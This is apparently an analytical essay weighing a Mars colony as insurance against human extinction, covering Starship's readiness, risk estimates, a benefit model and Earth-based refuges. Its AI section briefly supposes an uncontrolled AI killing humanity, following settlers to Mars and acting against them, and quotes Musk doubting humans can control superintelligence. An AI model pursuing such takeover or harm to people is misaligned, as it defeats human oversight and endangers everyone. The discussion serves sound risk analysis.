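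Starship cannot yet go to Mars because it uses most of its propellant to reach orbit, where tankers would have to refill it. Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026) reports that SpaceX has moved several tonnes of oxygen between one ship's own tanks, but as of August had not tried to transfer propellant between two ships. *What Elon Musk’s SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that, as of mid-November, nobody had demonstrated a transfer on the scale required. The propellant also has to stay extremely cold throughout the tanker flights.

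No one knows how many tankers a ship will need, either. Charlie Precourt of NASA's safety advisory panel has suggested that a Moon landing could take as many as 22 launches, while Musk expects six or eight. If each Mars ship needed 22 tankers, sending 570 ships a year would take about 13,000 launches, twice the highest number of launches in the estimate of Starship's soot.

The current launch window for Mars opened in November and lasts about a month, according to Space Daily. It is passing without a Starship launch. The next windows come around the end of 2028, in early 2031 and in the spring of 2033.

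### The Moon first

In January 2025 Musk wrote that SpaceX was going "straight to Mars" and called the Moon "a distraction", according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Musk says SpaceX shifting focus to 'self-growing city' on moon*. On 8 February 2026 he put the Moon first, describing the aim as a "self-growing city" there. He estimated that this could take less than 10 years, "whereas Mars would take 20+ years" (Bloomberg Government, *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away*, 2026). SpaceX has told investors that it is aiming for an uncrewed lunar landing in March 2027, according to Countryman (2026).

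Ships can leave for the Moon every 10 days and arrive in two, Musk wrote in a post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Abandons Mars Priority* (2026), so engineers can learn from mistakes much faster there than on Mars. Engineers would have about 365 chances in ten years to send a replacement part to the Moon, but only four or five to send one to Mars. This is a good argument for testing life support, repairs and shielding on the Moon. However, the Moon has even weaker gravity than Mars, no air to slow a landing ship, and very little carbon or nitrogen for growing food. A lunar city could therefore depend on Earth for longer, and some of what its builders learned would not apply to Mars.

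SpaceX's current dates for Mars are not entirely consistent. DW reports that the company plans its first uncrewed voyages by 2030, which would mean using the launch window at the end of 2028. In February, Musk wrote that SpaceX would begin building a Mars city "in about 5 to 7 years" (Arab News' *Musk says SpaceX focused on building self-growing city on Moon* (2026)), which points to the 2031 and 2033 windows. These dates could both be true if the first ships are only landing tests. But *Musk Embraces the Moon* interprets the post to mean that SpaceX will not launch any flights to Mars for five to seven years.

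Earlier dates have a poor record.

| Year of forecast | What Musk or SpaceX expected | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | An uncrewed Red Dragon capsule flies to Mars in 2018 | SpaceX cancelled it in 2017 |
| 2016 | People leave for Mars in 2024 | Starship was still making test flights that fell short of orbit |
| 2020 | People land on Mars in about 2026 | Nobody has left |
| 2024 | Five uncrewed Starships leave in 2026, and crews in 2028 | No Starship left in 2026, and the crews have no firm date |
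| 2025 | A 50% chance that uncrewed ships leave in 2026 | None left |

The 2025 forecast was more cautious, and Musk said then that missing the launch window would mean a two-year delay. In 2016, SpaceX estimated that the first crew was eight years away. Ten years later, it estimates that the start of a Mars city is five to seven years away, so the goal is only one to three years closer. This comparison may be too harsh on the company, because its plans are much harder to dismiss now that it has a rocket that can reach orbit and return, rather than just a drawing. Still, outsiders' estimates for settling Mars range from several decades to never, according to Fortune.

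Even if SpaceX now keeps to its schedule, an independent Mars colony is a long way off. If a Mars city takes more than 20 years from February 2026, it will not exist before 2046. Musk's plan for a million people involves about 1,000 ships in each launch window. At 100 passengers per ship, transporting them would take ten windows, or 21 years, once the whole fleet was flying.

A self-sustaining colony would also need people who grew up on Mars to have healthy children, and nobody could know whether they can until the first children born there reach adulthood. If the first crew landed in 2033 and the first baby was born in 2040, that child would be 25 in 2065. A fully self-sustaining colony before the 2060s is therefore very unlikely, and Gottlieb's estimate of at least a century seems more realistic.

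## Which catastrophes a colony would survive, and what that does to the odds

A Mars colony is useful as insurance only against disasters that would kill everyone on Earth but spare the settlers. Few dangers are likely to do both, and the main one is an engineered pandemic. Uncontrolled AI might kill everyone on Earth, but it could probably reach Mars as well. An asteroid or a volcanic winter could not reach Mars, but would probably leave some people on Earth alive.

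Killing everyone is hard because people are widely scattered and rely on modern infrastructure to different degrees, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out.

### What forecasters have estimated

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He meant the figures only "to show the right order of magnitude", as quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*. In 2022 Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran a forecasting tournament on similar questions. They asked specialists in each danger, and "superforecasters" with strong records of prediction, how likely that danger was to reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100.

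| Danger | Ord, 2020 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Specialists, 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural disasters | 0.01% | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | – | – |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | – | – |
| Other environmental damage | 0.1% | – | – |
| Uncontrolled AI | 10% | 0.4% | 3% |
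| All dangers, including some not listed | 17% | 1% | 6% |

Ord's figures are higher partly because they include outcomes that people survive, such as a collapse with no recovery. The tournament's AI figures are also out of date. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached that standard in July 2025.

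More recently, in March 2026, users of the public forecasting site Metaculus gave a mean estimate of 5% for extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about three percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

### Asteroids and supervolcanoes

Distance would protect a Mars colony almost completely from a natural disaster on Earth. But Ord put the chance of an asteroid more than 10 km across hitting Earth this century at about 1 in 150 million, because astronomers have found nearly all the asteroids of that size and none is on course to hit. Musk has warned of "a comet taking out a continent", according to Futurism's *Planet Killer*, but people on other continents would survive that. He added that bigger rockets might deflect such objects, which is a reason to build bigger rockets even without a colony.

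Supervolcanoes are a larger risk. Jonathan Rougier and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the biggest eruptions happen about once every 17,000 years, or a 0.6% chance per century. The ash and sulphur would dim sunlight and ruin harvests for several years. But people lived through the eruption of Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago, without granaries or canned food. If one such eruption in a hundred killed everyone, the risk of extinction would be about 0.006% per century, close to Ord's estimate.

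*The goodness of being multi-planetary*, an essay on the Oxford philosophy blog Practical Ethics, estimates a similar total risk from all natural dangers, based on how long species last. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and humans are unusually numerous and adaptable, so natural risk is unlikely to be much more than one in a million per year. That is 1 in 10,000 per century, which is too low to justify a colony on its own.

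### Nuclear war

The worst effect of a large nuclear war would probably be famine. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues modelled a war between the United States and Russia in which burning cities put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and found that more than five billion people would starve within two years. Other researchers think that far less soot would rise that high. Even in Xia's model, billions survive the first two years, and harvests hold up best in places such as Australia. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports Ord's estimate that nuclear war has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity. Given how many people survive in Xia's model, that estimate seems reasonable or a little high.

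Soot and fallout from a nuclear war would not reach Mars, but missiles could. Such an attack would be difficult, because the missiles would take months to arrive and nobody has built any that could make the trip. A reader's comment on the Practical Ethics essay understates this difficulty in claiming that sending a few warheads to Mars would cost little more than firing them at targets on Earth. A colony that stayed out of the war would have a good chance of surviving, provided it no longer needed supplies from either side.

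In July 2026 Musk credited the fall of Rome, and Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels about a collapsing galactic empire, with convincing him that people must expand beyond Earth to avoid "a potentially infinite dark age", according to Basenor's *Musk on Mars* (2026). He has since proposed using lasers to engrave human knowledge on stone or another durable material and storing it on the Moon and Mars. Tribuna's *Elon Musk propone resguardar el conocimiento humano en la Luna y Marte* (2026) reports that this plan has no date, budget or mission. Survivors of a collapse who had forgotten how to build engines could not fetch a library from the Moon, so copies on Earth would help them more.

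### Pandemics

Natural pandemics have killed huge numbers of people without coming close to killing everyone. Ord put the existential risk from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000 and from engineered ones at 1 in 30, according to 80,000 Hours. Someone designing a pathogen could combine traits that rarely occur together in nature, such as easy spread, a long delay before symptoms and a very high death rate. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about "mirror bacteria", which would be built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Immune systems might not recognise these bacteria, which could infect plants and animals as well as people and persist in soil.

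Distance would help a colony most in a pandemic. A six-month flight would act as a long quarantine, and most infections would cause symptoms on the way. But HIV can take ten years to cause serious illness, and spores can survive in cargo. Someone who wanted to kill all of humanity could also send the disease to Mars. It would spread quickly in a sealed habitat, because everyone would share the same air. The settlers' best defence would be to refuse every ship, but they could do that only if the colony could live without Earth.

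The case for Mars therefore depends heavily on the risk of engineered pandemics, which the tournament's specialists put at about 100 times the superforecasters' estimate. If the specialists are right, the danger is serious and a colony would be much more valuable as insurance against it than it would be on the superforecasters' estimate.

### Climate change and ecological collapse

The best-known case for treating climate change as a possible cause of extinction is "Climate Endgame", a 2022 paper by Luke Kemp and colleagues. They do not claim that extinction is likely. They call the possibility "dangerously underexplored" and give several reasons to study it:

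- Climate change played a part in all five of Earth's great mass extinctions, and in the fall of some past societies.
- Warming could exceed forecasts. In one model, low clouds over the oceans break up at about 1,200 parts per million of carbon dioxide, which adds about 8°C.
- In a fairly high-emissions scenario, two billion people could be living by 2070 in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C. About 30 million do now.
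- Famine, extreme weather, war and disease could strike together, and leave people less able to recover from some other catastrophe.

Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that climate research already relies too much on implausibly high emissions. Kemp and colleagues answered that the catastrophic risks were plausible and still neglected. Later projections support the critics on emissions. In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100. But that is a central estimate, so warming could exceed it and could continue after 2100.

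Even extreme warming would probably not kill everyone. In 2010 Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated that 11 to 12°C of warming would at times make most places where people now live too hot and humid for the human body to cool itself. Later experiments suggest that the body's limits are lower than they assumed. But people could still live at high latitudes and altitudes, and cool their buildings. John Halstead, who reviewed the evidence in 2022, struggled to build a model in which the direct risk of extinction exceeded 1 in 100,000.

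Ecological collapse from causes other than climate change is harder to assess. Losing all pollinating animals would cut world crop production by only about 5 to 8%, because the main grains do not need them. That would severely harm diets but would not cause human extinction. In 2018 Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza reviewed the planetary boundaries and judged climate change, fresh water and ocean acidification the most worrying. All three affect food or water, involve feedbacks, and can do damage that becomes visible only after long delays.

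None of this would affect Mars but, as Ord noted, even an Earth ten degrees warmer would be much more habitable than Mars. Milan, in *Mars as a refuge for humanity?*, quotes the Weinersmiths' description of a worst-case Earth as "Eden compared to Mars or the Moon".

Climate change matters more as a risk factor, because it could make wars more likely and leave governments less able to deal with other dangers. A colony could survive some of those wars, but only if it became self-sufficient before decline on Earth stopped the supply ships.

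### Artificial intelligence

Estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes estimates of the chance of catastrophe from the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who puts it at 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who puts it at 10 to 25%.

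Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These are personal judgements, and few people would accept the higher one. But if most of the danger comes in the next 20 years, a colony that becomes independent in the 2060s or later will be too late to help.

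Musk listed uncontrolled AI among the main risks to humanity this month, along with natural disasters and world war, according to Kommersant's *Маск назвал угрозы, способные уничтожить человечество* (2026). "I have always known that dangers from Earth will also pose dangers to Mars," he wrote in July, in a post that Basenor quotes. But he argued that the difficulty of travelling between the planets reduces those dangers on Mars.

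The standard reply comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to the investor Peter Thiel, as reported by UnHerd (2025), Hassabis told Musk that his AI would be able to follow Musk to Mars, and Musk "went quiet". Business Insider reports that Musk had not considered this before, and that it worried him enough to invest in DeepMind.

Hassabis has the stronger argument. Software can travel to Mars by radio in minutes. Settlers could cut the link, but they would depend on computers and robots to survive, and these would probably run AI systems developed on Earth. An AI capable of killing eight billion people could presumably also build a spacecraft. It might have a reason to do so if it needed raw materials, or if the settlers could threaten it later.

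Distance could still protect a colony in some cases. An AI might help a terrorist design a virus, or it might wreck Earth's infrastructure, including the machines it ran on. A colony might survive either, especially if it used only simple software. A colony that relied heavily on robots to make up for a small workforce would be more exposed.

Musk does not expect people to stay in charge anyway. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that humans would not control something vastly more intelligent than themselves, and that "most of what colonizes the galaxy will be robots". He hopes that an AI built to understand the universe would keep people around because they are interesting. By October he was suggesting that humanity's success might include spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological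 Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026). Under Greaves's definition, that outcome need not be an existential catastrophe, provided the machines are sentient, but robots would not need a city with breathable air.

### Tyranny and unknown dangers

A permanent world dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe even if it didn't kill everyone. In 2008 the economist Bryan Caplan guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. A free colony could preserve humanity's prospects, but distance would do little to protect it while Earth controlled its supplies. Thiel told the New York Times that Musk had come to believe the US government and AI would both follow him to Mars. Even an independent colony might have to defend itself against a government with the resources of a whole planet.

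The best argument for a colony may be the dangers nobody has thought of. Ord gave unforeseen dangers of human origin a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. Governments can stockpile vaccines against a pandemic, but they can't prepare specifically for a technology that doesn't exist yet. Practical Ethics points out that a refuge can help against some of these dangers anyway. We can only guess how many, since a new technology might reach Mars as easily as AI could.

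### A simple model

The protection a colony gives is a sum over all the dangers:

benefit = Σ (*p* × *q* × *s*)

Here *p* is the chance that a danger would kill everyone on Earth during the period, *q* is the chance that the colony can live without Earth by the time the danger strikes, and *s* is the chance that an independent colony survives it and can rebuild. Musk once raised the issue behind *q* by asking, "does the base become self-sustaining before spaceships from Earth stop going?" (quoted in ZME Science).

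The example below covers 2026 to 2126, and all its numbers are illustrative. It assumes a 4% chance that everyone on Earth dies, which is between the tournament's two totals. The attempt to build a colony has Gottlieb's 30% chance of success, and a successful colony becomes independent in 2086. Most of the risk is spread evenly over the century, so 40% of it falls after 2086, and *q* is 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%. AI risk comes earlier, with only 10% of it after 2086, so *q* for AI is 0.3 × 0.1 = 3%.

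| Danger | *p*, in 100,000 | *q* | *s* | Benefit, in 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes, natural pandemics | 10 | 12% | 90% | 1.1 |
| Nuclear war | 80 | 12% | 75% | 7.2 |
| Engineered pandemics | 500 | 12% | 70% | 42.0 |
| Climate and ecological collapse, directly | 10 | 12% | 90% | 1.1 |
| Uncontrolled AI | 3,000 | 3% | 5% | 4.5 |
| Unforeseen dangers | 400 | 12% | 50% | 24.0 |
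| Total | 4,000 | | | 79.9 |

The colony lowers the chance of extinction from 4% to 3.92%, a reduction of one-fiftieth. Practical Ethics suggests that a second world would at least halve the risk, but that assumes Mars is already flourishing and yearly risks are equal. Still, a reduction of 80 in 100,000 is a lot when the stakes are this high. Engineered pandemics account for more than half of that reduction. Using the superforecasters' estimate for engineered pandemics would lower the total reduction to about 39 in 100,000.

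### Changing the dates

The next table varies the date of independence and how early the risk comes. In the middle column, only AI risk comes early, as before. In the last column, every danger follows AI's timetable, with 30% of its risk remaining after 2056, 10% after 2086 and 5% after 2106.

| Colony independent in | Benefit if only AI risk comes early | Benefit if all risk comes early |
| --- | --- | --- |
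| 2056 | 145 | 70 |
| 2086 | 80 | 23 |
| 2106 | 40 | 12 |
| 2126 | 0 | 0 |

Delaying a colony from 2086 to 2106 halves its benefit. If humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous few decades, as Ord believes, a colony is worth far less than if the danger continues at a steady rate.

Stopping the count in 2126 understates the colony's value, because it would go on protecting people afterwards. If the risks other than AI stayed the same, its protection in the following century would be worth about 190 in 100,000. But a colony started decades later would provide the same protection in that century, as long as it was ready by 2126. The argument for starting now therefore depends mainly on the protection gained before 2126.

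### Decline and progress on Earth

Suppose the 30% chance of success already allows for a one-in-ten chance that war or collapse stops the ships before 2086. If ecological decline raised that to one in four, the chance of success would fall to

30% × 0.75 ÷ 0.9 = 25%,

and the benefit from 80 to 67. If the decline also delayed independence to 2106, because governments had less money for space, the benefit would fall to 33. Decline would give the colony more to insure as well, by making wars likelier. But a 10% rise in the risks from nuclear war and engineered pandemics would add only about 5 to the original benefit, while adding 58 to the risk itself.

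Reducing risks on Earth can also make a colony less valuable. If better laboratory rules, vaccines and air filters halved the risk from engineered pandemics, they would lower it by 250 in 100,000, about three times the colony's reduction of 80. The colony's benefit would then fall to 59 in 100,000, because there would be less risk for it to protect against.

Cost makes this rivalry sharper. If the colony cost $5 trillion, each 1-in-100,000 reduction in risk would cost about $63 billion. In 2021 an American commission on biodefence proposed a $10-billion-a-year programme. Running it for fifty years would cost $500 billion and would match the colony's value for money if it cut the risk from engineered pandemics by 1.6%.

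Ecological repair does not do well on this measure. If it halved the direct risk from climate and ecological collapse, and made the world stable enough to cut the risks from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers by 2%, it would lower the chance of extinction by about 25 in 100,000. This would cost trillions of dollars a year, though cheaper energy and less damage would offset much of that. The model also leaves out all the harm short of extinction that the work would prevent.

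### When the aims are complements and when they are rivals

A Mars programme also changes the risk on Earth. Adding those effects gives

net benefit = Σ (*p* × *q* × *s*) + *T* − *D* − *N*,

where *T* is the risk removed by technology transfer, *D* the risk added by diverting money, talent or attention from Earth, and *N* the risk from new dangers such as a race for territory. Suppose that methods of growing food without sunlight cut the risks from nuclear war and natural disasters by 2%. *T* is then about 2 in 100,000. If the programme weakened pandemic defences enough to raise that risk by 2%, *D* would be 10. The earlier illustration of rivalry in space, which added 3 in 10,000 to the total risk, makes *N* equal to 30. The net benefit is then

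80 + 2 − 10 − 30 = 42 in 100,000.

The figure would be 2 if independence came in 2106. If independence came in 2126, the programme would have made extinction more likely this century, because rivalry and diversion can begin with the first bases, before the colony is independent.

Work on Earth makes a colony more valuable when it raises *q* by a larger proportion than it lowers *p*. Ecological repair could well do this. If it raised the chance of success (*q*) from 25% to 30% and cut the risks that the colony insures against (*p*) by 2%, the colony would be worth about 18% more. Pandemic defence makes a colony less valuable, because it greatly reduces the colony's most important *p* and does little to raise *q*.

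A Mars programme makes Earth safer only if *T* is greater than *D* and *N* together. In the example *T* is far smaller, so the programme does not help Earth, although repairing Earth does help Mars. That could change if rival countries ran the programme jointly and trusted each other more as a result, since *N* would then be negative. Funding the programme with money that would not otherwise go to work on Earth's risks would also help, because *D* would then be close to zero.

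## Shelters on Earth as an alternative

Refuges on Earth, such as bunkers, submarines or whole islands, could also keep a group of people alive through a global catastrophe and let them rebuild afterwards. The usual argument for them is that anyone able to live on Mars could live more cheaply on Earth, even after a disaster.

### A ruined Earth and Mars today

The table compares Mars with Earth in the worst years after three disasters. Each Earth temperature is today's average of about 15°C adjusted by a change taken from climate models: a fall of 26°C after an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs, a fall of about 9°C after a war that puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and a rise of 12°C from extreme warming.

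| | Earth after a huge impact | Earth in a severe nuclear winter | Earth after extreme warming | Mars today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average temperature | −11°C | 6°C | 27°C | −55°C |
| Air pressure, millibars | about 1,013 | about 1,013 | about 1,013 | 6.35 |
| Oxygen in the air | 21% | 21% | 21% | 0.13% |
| Water | oceans, more ice | oceans, more ice | oceans, little ice | ice and a trace of vapour |
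| Gravity, m/s² | 9.81 | 9.81 | 9.81 | 3.71 |

In 2017, Julia Brugger and colleagues modelled the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs and found that the tropics cooled to an annual average of about 5°C. People with stored food and Stoner's blankets could live through that. They would also have air to breathe, since burning every plant on Earth would use only about 0.1% of the oxygen in the atmosphere. According to *Public health and nuclear winter*, a nuclear winter would bring less rain and more ultraviolet light as well as cold. People could still go outside without the pressure suits they would need on Mars.

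Farming would also be easier on Earth. *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade* calculates that 344 square metres of sugar beet and spinach, which both tolerate frost, could feed one person at normal yields. Yields in a nuclear winter would be lower. But on Mars the whole plot would need to be inside a sealed building. If the air inside were at half of Earth's pressure, the roof would have to withstand about five tonnes of force per square metre.

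Earth would be much easier to live on than Mars after any of these disasters, but people would have to survive the disaster first. An engineered pandemic could kill everyone while leaving the air, water and climate unchanged. Comparing how habitable the two planets would be therefore rules out impacts, nuclear winter and warming as good reasons to go to Mars, but it doesn't rule out pandemics, and protection from them makes up more than half of the colony's benefit in the simple model.

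### Repairing one planet or remaking another

The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson has made a related argument, that a species able to turn Mars into another Earth could also turn Earth back into itself. The quantities support him. To give Mars as much oxygen as people breathe at sea level, about 210 millibars, engineers would need

21,000 pascals ÷ 3.71 m/s² ≈ 5,700 kg per square metre,

or some 820 trillion tonnes over the whole planet. Bringing Earth's carbon dioxide down from 426 to 350 parts per million would mean removing about 600 billion tonnes from the air, and perhaps twice that once the oceans released some of what they have absorbed. By mass, the job on Mars is roughly 700 to 1,400 times bigger.

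This is a good argument against terraforming Mars as a response to climate change. It is weaker against building a colony, because settlers could live in sealed buildings without changing the planet. Engineering ability is also not the main thing missing on Earth.

### Bunkers and submarines

The philosopher Karim Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, designed an underground shelter for about 150 people aged 18 to 40. It would always be occupied, because people arriving after an outbreak began might bring in the infection. Citizens would be chosen by lot, as for jury duty, and would serve for about a year after several weeks in quarantine. A small nuclear reactor would power indoor farms, and frozen embryos would add genetic diversity. The crew could seal the shelter from inside. Jebari also suggests a temporary lock, triggered by a signal such as a stock-market crash, to stop people from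 rushing out to their families, though a false alarm would also lock them in.

Jebari expects the shelter's reactor to be its most expensive part, so uses the price of an American Ohio-class submarine, $2 billion, as a guide. Even at ten times that price, the shelter would cost $20 billion. Jebari scales up an estimate for a four-person lunar base to put a Moon colony of 80 people at $700 billion, plus $150 billion a year. The scaling is crude. Later modules should cost less than the first ones, but the estimate leaves out the industry the colony would need to support itself.

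*Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) treats "surface-independence", or complete isolation from Earth's surface, as the gold standard for refuges. A refuge could achieve this underground, underwater or in space. An underground refuge would have trouble getting rid of heat. Growing wheat under lamps takes nearly 6 kilowatts per person, so feeding 150 people would release almost 900 kilowatts of heat into a sealed space surrounded by rock. Baum and colleagues suggest piping the heat into the rock or groundwater, or building the refuge in ice.

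A submarine can release its heat into the sea. In 2017 Turchin and Green, in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, proposed converting an Ohio-class submarine, which carries 155 people. Its 24 missiles weigh 59 tonnes each. If supplies of the same weight replaced them and each person used 5 kg a day, they would last

24 × 59,000 kg ÷ (155 × 5 kg) ≈ 1,827 days,

or five years. The longest known stay underwater is about three months, however, and Turchin and Green think five years is also the longest a submarine could last without an overhaul in port. The crew would need a habitable shore by then.

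### Beckstead's doubts

Nick Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, argues that refuges would matter in very few disasters. A refuge saves humanity only if the people inside survive a global catastrophe and can then help civilisation recover when nobody outside could. He calls hostile AI "overkill" because it could destroy the refuge too. In an "underkill" disaster, enough people survive elsewhere for civilisation to recover without the refuge. Climate change and nearby supernovae could do damage that lasts too long for people in a refuge to wait out.

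Beckstead finds only two cases in which people in a refuge might plausibly be the sole survivors. One is a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to spread long-lasting fallout. No one is publicly known to have built one, and it probably could not spread fallout evenly enough to kill everyone. The other is an engineered pandemic, which would have to reach submarine crews and more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples to kill everyone outside the refuge. In a famine or social collapse, refuges would hold a tiny share of the world's food and skills, although a well-organised group might help scattered survivors to recover. Beckstead would rather fund biosecurity, nuclear security and emergency food production.

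Most of these doubts apply equally to Mars, since a colony is no help if AI destroys it or if billions survive on Earth. Mars has an advantage if Earth's environment suffers long-lasting damage, because a self-sustaining colony would not have to wait for Earth to recover. Turchin and Green also think Beckstead underestimates pandemics. Advances in synthetic biology could make artificial ones much more likely, and an attacker might release several diseases at once.

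### Islands and whole countries

Islands already have people, farms and factories. Boyd and Wilson, two New Zealand researchers, used crop models to assess which of 38 island nations could feed themselves in a nuclear winter. Five probably could, even in an extreme nuclear winter: Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands (University of Otago, 2023). Australia and New Zealand together have more than 30 million people, as well as universities and hospitals, so they are much closer to being a second civilisation than any bunker is.

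They would still struggle without trade. New Zealand has closed its only oil refinery, moves nearly all its food by road, and can't make many of the spare parts its farm machinery needs. Boyd and Wilson warn that it could revert to something like 18th-century farming. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* finds that the frost-resistant crops New Zealand now grows could not feed everyone, so the country would also need greenhouses or livestock fed on hardy grasses. The shortage of spare parts would be a smaller version of the one on Mars, and New Zealanders would not have to produce their own air while they solved it.

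No country does well in every kind of catastrophe. In *No Place to Hide?*, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 152 documents on nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts, pandemics and infrastructure failures. Australia came out best, though its alliance with the United States could make it a target. During the Covid-19 pandemic, islands had about 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194 elsewhere.

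A refuge from disease may not need to be an island. The Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) describes a study by Baum and Vanessa Adams, who judged that China and Western Australia both served as refuges during the first two years of Covid-19. But Covid killed only a small share of the people it infected. With a far deadlier disease, people would have more reason to obey border controls, but workers might also stop coming to work at ports and power stations.

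### Food without sunlight

Another approach is to feed everyone instead of sheltering a few. Adin Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, imagines that every crop dies at once and none will grow again. If this happened in September, when American food stocks are lowest, rationing could make them last 21 or 22 months. *Nonindustrial pretreatment and enzymes can yield sufficient calories from lignocellulosic biomass* estimates that the world has only four to six months of food in stock.

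Richards's preferred replacement is bacteria that feed on natural gas, which companies already grow for animal feed. Factories able to supply all of America's calories would cost about $530 billion and use 16% of the country's gas production and 6% of its electricity. Growing crops under lamps would take almost seven times the electricity the country generates. The bacteria do not provide complete nutrition, so people would need other foods or supplements. The plan also assumes that industry survives intact, which is unlikely after a nuclear war, so it would work better after an eruption or an attack on crops.

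### Costs and readiness

The table uses the proposals' own prices, and the illustrative $5 trillion for a Mars colony.

| | Converted submarine | Jebari's shelter | Food from gas, for the US | Mars colony |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | $0.1–1 billion | $2–20 billion | $530 billion | $5 trillion |
| People protected | 100–300 | about 150 | 340 million | a million |
| Readiness | submarines exist, conversion untested | technology exists, full design untested | smaller plants exist | 2060s or later |
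| Time without outside help | months, perhaps five years | decades | as long as industry runs | indefinite |
| Most useful against | war, fallout, some pandemics | war, fallout, pandemics | loss of crops or sunlight | pandemics, some unforeseen dangers |

Turchin and Green also price a fleet of ten purpose-built submarines at $100 billion, ready by 2040. They guess that submarines would have a 1 to 10% chance of saving humanity, depending on the disaster. In the simple model, engineered pandemics have a 500 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone by 2126, and 86% of that risk falls after 2040. The fleet would therefore lower extinction risk by 4 to 43 in 100,000. Each 1-in-100,000 reduction would cost $2 billion to $23 billion, compared with about $63 billion for the colony. Crews and maintenance might double the fleet's cost, but it would still reduce risk for less money than the colony. These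 estimates rest on guesses, but they suggest that a few good refuges would be a better first purchase than a colony.

### What Mars has that shelters lack

Shelters on Earth are close to the danger. Enemies could target a bunker in a war, and desperate or infected people might force their way in. Jebari would keep the location secret, but secrets leak. A journalist exposed the bunker that the US government had built for Congress under a hotel in West Virginia. A disease that persisted in soil could also outlast the supplies of a submarine used as a shelter. A colony on Mars would be much harder to reach, and its people would not have to return to Earth.

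Governments might also neglect a shelter, because it does nothing visible in an ordinary year and a legislature looking for savings could close it long before anyone needed it. Settlers on Mars would have to maintain their habitat every day because they lived there. This objection applies to bunkers but not to islands such as Australia, whose residents would also have to maintain the place where they live.

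A shelter also would not grow. A Mars colony of a million people could have its own industry and might eventually settle other worlds, whereas 150 survivors from a shelter would have to start again almost from nothing. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Beckstead quotes, thinks a hundred people might have to begin as hunters and gatherers. However, the survivors would inherit Earth's mines, tools and libraries.

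In a Practical Ethics essay on becoming multi-planetary, Anders Sandberg grants that refuges on Earth would be cheap compared with settling Mars. But Mars would be better isolated from disease and weapons, and signal delays would limit the spread of dangerous information. He thinks a Moon habitat would have nearly the same advantages, and that asteroid settlements could also scatter and move. Preventing particular disasters might do more good than any refuge, though a refuge also offers some protection against unforeseen ones. Sandberg concludes that space refuges "are not crazy" but that it is unclear whether they are the best use of money. He also credits Musk with trying to make them feasible.

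Shelters could provide some protection in the decades before a colony was independent enough to benefit from that isolation.

### Life support underground

A shelter sealed off from Earth's surface for decades would need to recycle air and water much as a Mars habitat does. Many shelters could manage with less, since people sheltering from a nuclear winter could breathe outside air and those avoiding a pandemic could filter it. Storing food is also easier on Earth. At 0.6 kg of dry rice a day each, 150 people would eat about 660 tonnes in 20 years, enough to fill a third of an Olympic swimming pool. Sending that much to Mars would take seven ships. Rice alone is not an adequate diet, but a shelter could store most of its calories and grow vegetables.

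Making food without plants could help both on Mars and in shelters on Earth. *Chemical Synthesis of Food from CO₂ for Space Missions and Food Resilience* (García Martínez, Alvarado and colleagues, 2021) found that equipment for making food chemically would be more efficient than prepackaged meals on long voyages. *Making Food Without Using Plants or Animals* (University of Alaska Fairbanks, 2022) reports that the process can turn 10 to 21% of the electricity it uses into food energy, in the form of glycerol, a common additive, though nobody could live on glycerol alone. At that rate, supplying an adult's 2,500 kilocalories a day would take about 0.6 to 1.2 kilowatts, compared with nearly 6 for wheat grown under lamps. An underground shelter would also have far less heat to remove.

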